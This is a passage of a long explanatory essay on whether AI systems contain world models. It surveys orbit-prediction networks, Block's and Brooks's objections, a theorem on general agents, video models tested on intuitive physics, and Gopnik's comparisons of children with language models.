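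But Liu and colleagues had an easier problem than Vafa's group did. They gave every sun the same mass, whereas in the earlier experiment the masses ranged from half to five times our Sun's. The sun's mass can't be inferred from two positions. The network would need at least a third to determine how sharply the path bends, so a context of two could not have worked on the original data. Liu and colleagues also chose two because they already knew the form of Newton's laws.

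The two groups also measured different things. Probes can show that a network represents a force, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether it would use that representation in a new task. Their test is harder to pass, and the reply doesn't show that the short-memory network would pass it.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to the leading language models. The orbit network had 109 million parameters and was trained only on coordinates. The leading models have been trained on physics textbooks, can write out their reasoning and can often run code. They can use Newton's law without having to discover it, provided they recognize when it applies.

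Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with three reasoning models released in 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing numbers without saying that they were forces. The models had the information that the object was a planet orbiting a sun, but most of their answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to those answers were again wrong. The test covered only five solar systems, and far more capable models have appeared since, so it is weak evidence about current ones. It shows that a model can fail to apply a law from its training text to unlabelled data, much as people who have passed a physics course still draw curved paths for a ball leaving a curved tube.

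The small networks are better evidence about training than about the limits of AI. They show that a network can succeed at one prediction task by several internal methods, some of which are useless for anything else. A system that has to succeed at many tasks may have fewer methods that work, and there is a theorem to that effect about general agents.

### Does a poor memory help?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell guesses that people form abstract models because they have little working memory, slow processing and limited energy, and because their surroundings keep changing. People can't store the enormous number of narrow rules that a network with billions of parameters can, so they have to find something shorter. She writes that machines may need similar constraints to form such models.

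The orbit experiments fit this idea well, since a network switched from fitting curves to using forces when it lost access to most of the past. The line-walk also gives some support. Older, recurrent networks can't look back at earlier inputs, so they have to carry everything forward in a fixed-size summary. One of them, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92 with five pads, well above the transformer's 0.48 and 0.68. But the LSTM had no such advantage in Othello, where it scored 0.56 and 0.61.

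Giving a network fewer internal numbers to work with had a different effect. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large taxi network, which used 1,600 numbers for each token, with one that used 384. The smaller network had about as good a map, but it kept its place better and succeeded on 78% of routes with detours, compared with 63% for the larger one. So the tighter limit went with more reliable use of the map, but not with a more abstract map.

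A limit seems to help when it matches the structure of the problem. A planet's next position depends only on its last two positions, if the sun's mass is known, but a network that could remember only the last two words of a story would never learn who has the jam. Human limits don't guarantee that people will find the right physical laws either. People can apparently imagine only one moving ball at a time, yet nobody knew Newton's laws until the 17th century.

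These studies give more support to the other half of Mitchell's suggestion, about changing surroundings. The taxi network trained on random walks encountered streets and situations that efficient routes avoid, and it was the only one of the original three networks to form a good map.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version of the test that the orbit network failed. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. According to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Hassabis offers this "Einstein Test" as a way to recognise artificial general intelligence, which he now expects within two to three years.

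*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes early attempts at such tests. An independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had puzzled physicists of the time. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses to explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. But the model mostly failed, and produced prose that sounded like physics in the style of its sources.

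Another team, led by computer scientist Nick Levine, built a model meant to contain no information from after 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents often carry wrong dates, and later material gets mixed in when libraries scan them. If later text leaked into the data for the 1911 test, a model might pass by repeating text it was trained on. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than frontier models use for training.

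General relativity makes the test especially demanding because Newton's laws already predicted the planets' motions almost perfectly in 1911, apart from a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A system trained only to predict the data would have gained almost nothing by replacing Newton's laws. 张 reports that Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that advances like Einstein's start from a few awkward facts and require a new explanation rather than a generalisation from a mass of data. Zahavy argues that language models can't yet do this.

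Results in mathematics suggest that the gap is narrowing. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the taxi and the orbit studies, calls this real conceptual progress because the system introduced new abstractions, on a small scale, instead of searching by brute force. He adds that it built on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Much human mathematics does too, and Einstein drew on special relativity and 19th-century geometry when he developed general relativity.

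## Must a system that succeeds at many tasks contain a world model?

The orbit network could predict planets without Newton's law because it had only one task, and fitting ellipses was good enough for that. A system that succeeds at thousands of different tasks seems harder to explain in this way. The argument from competence runs as follows:

1. The system succeeds at many varied tasks, including some unlike any in its training.
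2. Only a model of the world could explain such success.
3. So the system has a model of the world.

Two of the taxi networks looked excellent until researchers added detours, which is a reason to check claims of success carefully. But even when a system's competence is real, something other than a world model might explain it, and two well-known objections describe what that could be.

### A table of conversations and a robot insect

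In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages with both. Programmers first list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. After each message from the judge, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Block thought that this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance.

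Nobody could build Block's machine. The rough figures he considers are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible answers.

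The same reply works against the claim that only a world model could possibly explain success, but not against the more modest claim that a world model best explains what existing systems do, because existing systems have limited memory. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12.

Ruling out the table still leaves other explanations. Block also sketched a more practical machine with a smaller stock of conversations and "a bag of tricks", which is much like a bag of heuristics. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, given what has been discovered inside language models, it is increasingly hard to defend either the table or shallow heuristics as a full explanation. That seems right about the table, but the evidence on heuristics is more mixed,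 since Othello-GPT uses many narrow rules to work out its board.

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a different objection, arguing that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps sensing its surroundings can respond to what it finds, so it doesn't need an internal copy that may be wrong or out of date. A cleaning robot that turns whenever it bumps into something can cover most of a room without a floor plan. University at Buffalo's *Brooks* (2003), a set of course notes, explains that he wanted to start with simple but complete machines, such as robotic insects, and work up from there. Brooks did not rule out models altogether. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the idea, quotes his later statement that a robot could have "representations which are partial models of the world".

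Brooks's objection is more serious for real machines, because robots of this kind exist. But sensing only helps a robot with what has already happened. If it has to commit to an action before it can look, it needs some other basis for choosing.

### The theorem

Zhu notes that a system trained only to choose good actions often captures parts of its environment implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that under certain conditions such a system must do so. They use the reinforcement-learning definition of a world model, an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

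The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent (the system that chooses the actions) sees the complete state at every step and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

A simple goal is a set of desired states or actions with a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of simple goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

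The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to some depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its maximum failure rate. With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 48% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves 60% of the time.

To read a probability off the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues in effect offer it a bet. Suppose that a robot lives in a building with a stiff door, which opens on 35% of pushes and then swings shut. The researchers know nothing about the door. They give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

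- turn left first, then push the door 20 times and have it open at most *k* times
- turn right first, then push the door 20 times and have it open more than *k* times

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier alternative, and its first move shows which one it picked. The researchers repeat the question with different values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Perfect robot turns | Robot with δ = 0.5 turns |
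|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% | Right | Right |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% | Right | Either way |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% | Left | Either way |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% | Left | Left |

A perfect robot first turns left when *k* is 7, so the researchers estimate that the door opens on 35% of pushes (7/20). The estimate is exact here only because 35% of 20 is a whole number. A robot with δ = 0.5 may pick the worse alternative if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could first turn left at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 30%, 35% or 40%. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, the researchers can recover the whole model without looking inside the robot.

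If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with 20 pushes has a depth of 41, because it has one opening move and two steps for each push (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the required result). The error is therefore guaranteed to be at most 0.107 for the perfect robot and 0.151 for the other. With 2,000 pushes, the perfect robot's limit falls to 0.011. Even an agent that usually fails must have accurate probabilities if it stays within its failure rate on long enough goals.

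The robot can still be ignorant of rare events. If the door opened on one push in a thousand, a prediction of "no openings in 20 pushes" would be right 98% of the time, so the robot would do very well by treating the door as permanently stuck.

The bet also shows why Brooks's robots don't refute the theorem. The robot making the bet has to turn left or right before it pushes the door, so it can't wait to see what the door does.

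The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If an agent's only goal is to have a light on at the next step, and it can use either of two switches, it needs to know only which switch is more likely to work. The right choice is the same whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. If both switches are equally likely to work, either choice is optimal, whatever that probability is. Richens and colleagues use this last case to prove that the choices of such an agent put no limits on the probabilities. In longer goals, the number *k* provides a scale for measuring the probabilities, but one-step goals have no equivalent.

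### What the choices leave open

The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need". The theorem shows that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

Block's table illustrates the difference. Suppose programmers worked out the best move for every goal and situation, and stored only the moves. The table would meet the theorem's conditions perfectly, and the method above would recover the door's 35% from it, although the table would never simulate a door. So the theorem shows that even Block's machine would have to carry the information that a model carries, but it doesn't refute his argument.

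The theorem doesn't show that the model is compact either. A model of a world with 20 states and 5 actions needs only 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The number of possible goals grows much faster than exponentially with their depth. A system with limited memory could therefore handle all of them more easily by storing the probabilities and computing its choices from them than by storing a choice for each goal. This argument for a compact model is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem, and a system that handles only some of the goals might manage with heuristics.

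Success at these goals also doesn't require much planning. The goals have no deadline, so an agent only has to get its first move right, which takes some arithmetic with the probabilities. After that, it can act at random until it happens to have done everything required. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to agents that can't see the complete state. Cifuentes suggests that the result might no longer hold if agents had to be quick.

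The recovered model need not resemble a human one. It is a list of probabilities for states that the researchers defined, with no objects, forces or reasons in it. By contrast, people who imagine a falling tower seem to know roughly why blocks fall, but they often get the probabilities wrong.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' experience grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.155 to 0.031 for the longest goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, so the method seems to work even with more failure than the proof allows. But these agents had learned explicit models and used them to plan. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it is not evidence that agents built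 without an explicit model acquire one.

A bigger problem is that perhaps no imperfect agent meets the conditions for very long goals. If an agent's way of doing one step is 99% as likely to work as the best way, and a goal requires that step 70 times in a row, its chance of success is about half the best possible. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. They conclude that researchers should expect accurate models only of the parts of an environment where an agent does well.

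Lu and colleagues also devised a test to find those parts and tried it in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door in places where the agent had passed the test, it fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. It often went round in loops when they put a pen and paper in places where it had failed. The test requires a good estimate of the true probabilities, so researchers can use it to confirm that an agent has modelled something they already understand, but not to find out what else it has learned.

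### Proofs and programs

The AI systems of late 2026 work in settings far messier than these, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Their successes can still be evidence of a world model, but the strength of that evidence depends on the task.

The system that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 can't have looked up the answer, because nobody had found it. This is about as strong as evidence against a stored table of answers can be. It is much weaker evidence of a model of the world, because the result of each step in a proof follows exactly from known rules, and the difficulty is in finding a useful step among the many valid ones. A system could be very good at finding useful steps, and have a rich model of the mathematical objects involved, without representing how a door or a pulley behaves.

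Long software tasks are closer to the goals in the theorem because the agent has to complete many steps in order, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. But the agent can also run the program, read the error message and try again. It can then check the program itself instead of relying on an internal model of it, much as Brooks's robots use the room. Code that works on the first run is therefore better evidence of a model than code that works after 40 failed tests. The most informative steps are those the agent can neither test nor undo, such as deleting old files from a database that has no backup. These steps also break the theorem's assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was.

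It may also be unclear which part of such an agent contains the model. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), current agents built on language models often have partial components of a world model, usually spread across their prompts, weights, stored data, tools and controlling code. An agent's success is evidence about all of these together. Some of what it appears to know about a program may be stored in a file of notes rather than in the network.

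Success at many long tasks gives the most direct evidence on two of the six criteria. If the tasks are really new, success shows that the system can apply what it learned to new situations. Under the theorem's conditions, it also shows that the system's choices reflect accurate information about how states change.

Success at many tasks is weaker evidence on whether a system tracks states, because the agent in the original theorem observes the complete state at every step. A software project is a better test, since most of the files are out of view at any moment. Success also leaves open whether the system uses a model, which researchers can test by intervening on the system's activations.

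The theorem covers "what if" questions about actions the agent could take, but not about how things would have gone had the past been different. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent knows what causes what. If a warning light and an engine fault always appear together, a driver can handle the car perfectly without knowing which causes the other, until someone disconnects the light. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it adapts well to a large set of such changes, which is a more demanding test than doing many tasks in an unchanging world.

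The theorem doesn't show whether a system revises its model, because it applies to a fully trained agent in a world whose probabilities stay fixed. A robot could win every bet about the stiff door, then keep betting as if the probability were still 35% after someone oiled the hinges.

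## Do systems trained on video learn physics as infants do?

The theorem about general agents applies to any agent that succeeds at enough goals, whether or not its designers gave it a world model. Some developers prefer to build one in. Oh calls such a model explicit because a dedicated part of the system predicts what happens next. An implicit model, which a language model might have, exists only in a network's general representations.

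A typical explicit model has four parts. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers. A memory combines that list with earlier ones and with the system's actions, a dynamics model predicts the next list, and a decoder can turn any list back into an image. To simulate a future, the system encodes one real image and then uses its own predictions instead of encoding new images. The dynamics model usually gives probabilities, so the system can sample several futures from the same starting point.

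### The case against relying on language

LeCun, the best-known advocate of this approach, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). He raised about $1 billion for it, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). LeCun accepts that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he doesn't expect them to lead to real intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He wants a model that lets an AI system "predict the consequences of its own actions", as he puts it in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

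The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, makes a related argument that puts more emphasis on space. She writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, such as how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. Robotics gives investors a practical reason to care about world models. Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University told the Associated Press that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, and is much more complex than predicting the next word.

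People who expect language-based systems to be enough can answer with Sutskever's argument that predicting text well requires working out what produced it. They can also object that the amount of visual data overstates how much information a child gets from it, because each moment of vision largely repeats the one before, whereas writers mostly record what seemed worth recording. Developers now also train many language models on pictures and video. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether predicting words should remain the core of a machine's training than about whether it should learn from images.

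### Two ways to predict a video

LeCun favours a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, describe how the video version, V-JEPA, learns:

1. A program hides part of a clip, usually one large block of the picture for the clip's whole length.
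2. An encoder turns the visible part into a representation, a set of numbers that describes it.
3. Another network, the predictor, uses these numbers to predict the representation of the hidden part.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the representation that the predictor should have given. Training then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The encoder could make this task trivial by giving every clip the same representation. To help prevent that, the copy changes only slowly, as a running average of the encoder's past weights.

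The rival design predicts the picture itself. In the simplest version, a network receives some frames and predicts the colour of every pixel in the next ones. Most current video generators instead work on a compressed version of the video. They start from random noise, remove it step by step, and use a decoder to turn the result into pixels. *Physics-Informed Video Generation via Mixture-of-Experts Latent Alignment* (2026) notes that developers optimise these generators mainly for how the video looks and how well it fits the request, so the generators learn physical regularities only implicitly.

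Suppose a ball rolls behind a tree on a windy day. Training penalises a pixel predictor for every leaf it gets wrong, and the leaves cover far more pixels than the ball. JEPA's encoder can leave the fluttering leaves out of its representation, because the predictor could never get them right. But it can also leave out things that matter, such as the ball's colour.

Pixel predictors trained to minimize squared error also blur uncertain outcomes. Suppose the ball is equally likely to come out on the left or the right, and that the ball has brightness 1 and the background 0. If a network predicts brightness *b* for a spot on the left where the ball might appear, its average squared error there is ½(1 − *b*)² + ½*b*². This is smallest when *b* is ½, so the network does best by predicting a half-faded ball on each side. Generators that start from noise avoid this blur by producing one sharp outcome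 at a time, though that outcome may still be physically impossible.

### Prediction error as surprise

Researchers can test either design with the method that psychologists use on infants, measuring surprise by the size of the network's prediction error in place of looking time. PLATO, a system that Luis Piloto and colleagues described in 2022, was an early success. Its designers gave it the outlines of the objects in each frame and had it represent each object separately, which built in something like the infant's assumption that the world consists of objects.

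Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a model trained on video, on pairs of videos that were the same except for one impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. Throughout each video, V-JEPA predicted the representation of the next few frames. The researchers measured its error by comparing each prediction with the representation of the frames that actually followed. V-JEPA passed if its error was larger for the impossible video.

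On IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, it picked the impossible video 98% of the time. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel, where guessing would give about 50%. A pixel predictor and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. All these scores are best cases, because the researchers gave each system whichever length of preceding video suited it best.

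To find out which principles V-JEPA had learned, they trained five smaller versions on instructional videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks.

| Principle | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
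| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Moving objects keep moving | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

V-JEPA showed no reliable advantage for colour, collisions or solidity. Infants, by contrast, passed Baillargeon's rotating-screen test of solidity at four and a half months. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn about them. V-JEPA also lacks the ability to take actions into account in its predictions, which LeCun considers essential to a world model.

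Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. Their results support this for object permanence and continuity, at least in short, simple scenes, but don't show that infants learn these principles in the same way. Whether a system can learn solidity without core knowledge remains open, because V-JEPA didn't learn it.

### A harder test

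*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Its scenes look realistic, the camera often moves, and objects stay out of sight for longer. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that either has a brick on it or doesn't, and the ball either bounces off course or rolls straight on. The ball should bounce only if the brick is there, so each movement is possible in one video and impossible in another. A network therefore can't score better just by making larger errors on one kind of movement.

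| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Abstract representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Abstract representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |

People got 96.4% right on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA had equalled or beaten people recruited online on the original IntPhys, which alone would have suggested that it matched human intuitive physics. Its near-chance score on IntPhys 2 suggests that it had learned something much narrower. Even the 57.5% for V-JEPA 2 is generous, because Bordes and colleagues ran most systems about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result.

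Cosmos did almost as well as V-JEPA 2 on the original test, which complicates the argument for JEPA. Cosmos works on compressed video that a decoder can turn back into pictures. Predicting in an abstract space that the network has learned for itself may help, but a model can score well on simple scenes without it.

Limited memory may explain part of the collapse. Current JEPA models process three or four seconds of video at a time, but the clips in IntPhys 2 last about ten. If the frames showing the ball are no longer in the system's input, its error should not increase when the ball fails to return. The system would then have failed to track states, the first of the six criteria, but it might still have learned how objects behave. The systems also date from mid-2025 or earlier. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a newer JEPA consistently made larger errors when objects jumped to a random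 place in three simulated environments, but a sudden jump in full view is much easier to detect than a ball that fails to return.

### Do video generators obey the laws?

A video generator can be tested more directly, because anyone can watch what it produces. If it has learned a law, it should apply that law to speeds or sizes outside the range of its training videos. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites work by Bingyi Kang and colleagues which found that even larger generators fail to do this for basic mechanics and instead imitate the nearest training example. For instance, a generator trained only on slow and fast balls might make a medium-speed ball slow down or speed up until it matches the balls in its training videos. *Phantom* (2026) attributes this failure to the training objective, which rewards plausible frames without requiring the network to represent any physical quantity.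 The orbit network had a similar weakness, since it predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly without computing the force on them.

The generator may contain more information about physics than its videos show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* ran the generating process backwards on real videos and trained probes on the network's internal states. The probes distinguished physically plausible events from implausible ones, even for laws that the network's own videos broke. Two-year-olds who search behind the wrong door show a similar gap, if Spelke interpreted infants' looking times correctly. But probes alone don't show that the generator uses this information.

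The most thorough recent test covers ordinary situations rather than unfamiliar ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight generators the first frame of 40 simple experiments and measured what happened in the 1,280 videos they produced. Nobody knows how many metres a pixel represents in such a video, so the researchers looked for relationships in which the scale cancels out. If someone throws a ball at 45 degrees with speed *v*, and gravity is *g*, then:

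- greatest height: *H* = *v*²/4*g*
- distance to landing: *R* = *v*²/*g*

The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed, the gravity or the size of the picture. The distance an object falls should be proportional to the square of the time.

The best generator, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. Animations that the researchers drew to obey the laws averaged 97.53 for their physics, so measurement error doesn't explain the generators' low scores. All eight generators scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels, where the correct result is a still picture. They averaged only 26.61 on free fall, even though all of those videos were smooth and coherent, and coherence alone earns up to 15 points. None scored above 26.06 on a collision between two equal masses.

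Every generator scored zero for physics on a test in which a piece of ice melts with a stone inside it. The water level should drop slightly if the ice was floating, because the stone displaces less water once it sinks. Many adults would probably get this wrong too. Free fall is a fairer comparison, because people judge such simple motion well by eye.

### Training on a child's view

V-JEPA 2 learned from far more video than any child could watch. Researchers have therefore trained networks on recordings from cameras that young children wore on their heads. The table converts each amount of video into days, months or years of a child's life, assuming the child is awake ten hours a day.

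| Training video | Hours | Waking life |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2's training set | 1.73 million | About 470 years |
| BabyView, 34 children | 868 | 87 days |
| SAYCam, three children | 472 | 47 days |
| One child from BabyView | 132 | 13 days |

The youngest infants who looked longer at Baillargeon's impossible event, at three and a half months, had been awake for perhaps 1,000 hours.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2. It scored 50%, the same as guessing, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2 in the same study. They suggest that children may learn physics by relating what they see to their own movements, which the model had no information about. They may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because every system scored too close to chance to tell whether one kind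 of training is better than another.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had much more success with a different design. Their network, BabyZWM, receives one frame from BabyView and a random tenth of the pixels from a frame less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. The visible pixels show how things have moved, which removes most of the uncertainty that makes pixel predictors produce blurry images. The researchers can ask "what if" questions by editing the input. For instance, if they shift one small patch of a cup, the network predicts that the rest of the cup moves too and the table doesn't, so they can tell which pixels belong to the cup.

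BabyZWM's physics tests used short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pulling away an object that supports another. BabyZWM got nearly everything right, as did V-JEPA 2 with its usual training, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did not. A version of BabyZWM trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child did about as well as the full one, even when it was trained on the recordings only once, in roughly the order the child had lived through them. By comparison, when Garrido and colleagues trained a V-JEPA on only 128 hours of video, they repeated those hours about 2,000 times.

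This is good evidence that a child's view contains enough information to learn some physics, and that a network can learn it by predicting pixels. But the test is lenient, because a prediction only has to resemble the real outcome more than the unchanged first frame. It also leaves out object permanence, which a network that sees two frames at a time cannot represent. The researchers also supplied the instructions for turning predictions into answers, such as shifting a patch to find an object. They compare these instructions to circuits that evolution might have provided, so their account of infants still includes something innate, though much less than Spelke's core knowledge.

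### Questions that are easy for people

The AI systems most people use are language models that also accept images, and their weaknesses now lie more in seeing than in reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and four close variants of each question.

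Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with these than with questions about text. This fits LeCun's view that language is a poor foundation for dealing with the physical world. A model that miscounts the mugs starts with the wrong state, and reasoning about that state will not correct it. Models also show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

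Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong, so the 73% doesn't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Only 16 of the 544 questions are about common-sense physics, such as gravity and hidden objects. The exam shows that the best models' visual perception is usually correct but not reliable. It provides much less evidence about what they predict a ball will do when it rolls out of sight.

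## Can AI systems learn and revise causal models by experiment, as children do?

V-JEPA learned physics from recordings that people had made, and it could not touch anything in them. An 11-month-old who has just seen a toy hover tends to pick it up and drop it. This difference is central to Gopnik's argument about what AI systems lack.

### Passing on knowledge or finding it out

In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik distinguished transmission, in which people learn what others have already found out, from truth-seeking, in which a learner forms a theory, tests it by acting on the world and revises it when it fails. They argued that language models only transmit. According to Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task*, they called the models "powerful new cultural technologies" and compared them to writing, print and libraries, which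 store and pass on knowledge but don't discover it.

Gopnik and three co-authors restated the view in *Large AI Models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), and she has since explained it with folk tales. A John Templeton Foundation account of one of her talks describes two of them. Popular fears about AI follow the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control. Gopnik thinks stone soup is a better story. Travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and villagers add carrots, onions and chicken until the soup is good. In her comparison, the stones are the models, and the food is the writing of millions of people, plus the work of those who label data and rate answers. Gopnik uses both stories again in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) and adds a third, about a digital child.

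In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, Gopnik describes her two-year-old son trying to eat an avocado with a spoon. He banged the avocado, picked it up and turned it over, and got very little into his mouth. She argues that surprise alone seldom changes a child's theory. In her view, a surprise leads the child to do something that might reproduce or explain it, and the result changes the theory.

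She compares this to simulated annealing, a computer science method that first jumps widely among possible solutions and then makes smaller and smaller adjustments. Young children's thinking resembles the early stage, which may be why they accept an unusual rule, such as that a machine needs two blickets, more readily than adults do.

Her description fits language models' initial training on text but fits later stages less well. Developers now also train models by trial and error on mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem, a checker tests the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The feedback depends on whether the answer works, so the model can be rewarded for an answer nobody has written down.

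Models trained in this way have found things that nobody could have taught them. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether loops can cover every line of a network exactly twice. Language models can now introduce novel ideas in mathematics, contrary to Big Think's article, which had concluded that they don't introduce such ideas and would never think of an aeroplane in a world where only birds flew.

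Agents built on language models also act and observe the results. A model that changes one line of a program and runs it again intervenes in Pearl's sense, much like a child who puts one block on a blicket detector.

But Gopnik told the Templeton Foundation's writer that before changing her mind, she would want to see a system explore the external world by itself and "change what it thought based on its exploration". Solving a conjecture doesn't meet that standard, because the rules of mathematics are known in advance and someone else chose the problem. The open questions are whether a system can choose informative experiments in an unfamiliar environment, and whether it keeps what it learns.

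### Children and models on the same tasks

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik supported their argument with a test of tool use. They asked 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults to solve everyday problems without the usual tool. In one problem, they had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler goes with compasses but doesn't help, while the teapot has a round base to trace. Children chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 96%. GPT-4 chose it 76% of the time, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, 9%.

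The older model did far worse than the 33% expected from guessing, so it must have tended to pick the object that usually appears alongside the missing tool, as one would expect of a system that relies on which words go together. GPT-4 came out only a few months later and scored within ten points of the children. The study is therefore good evidence about the models of early 2023, but it does little to show a lasting limit.

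In experiments with blickets, language models make errors like those of adults. In 2022, Kosoy and colleagues reported that young children who could try blocks on a virtual detector learned its general rule, while many leading machine-learning methods had trouble generalising in the same environment. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let language models explore a text version of the detector. The models did well when any one blicket would start the detector but struggled when it needed two at once, even when the evidence for the two-blicket rule was just as good. Adults have the same bias, and models that learn from adults' writing may well pick up their assumptions about machines.

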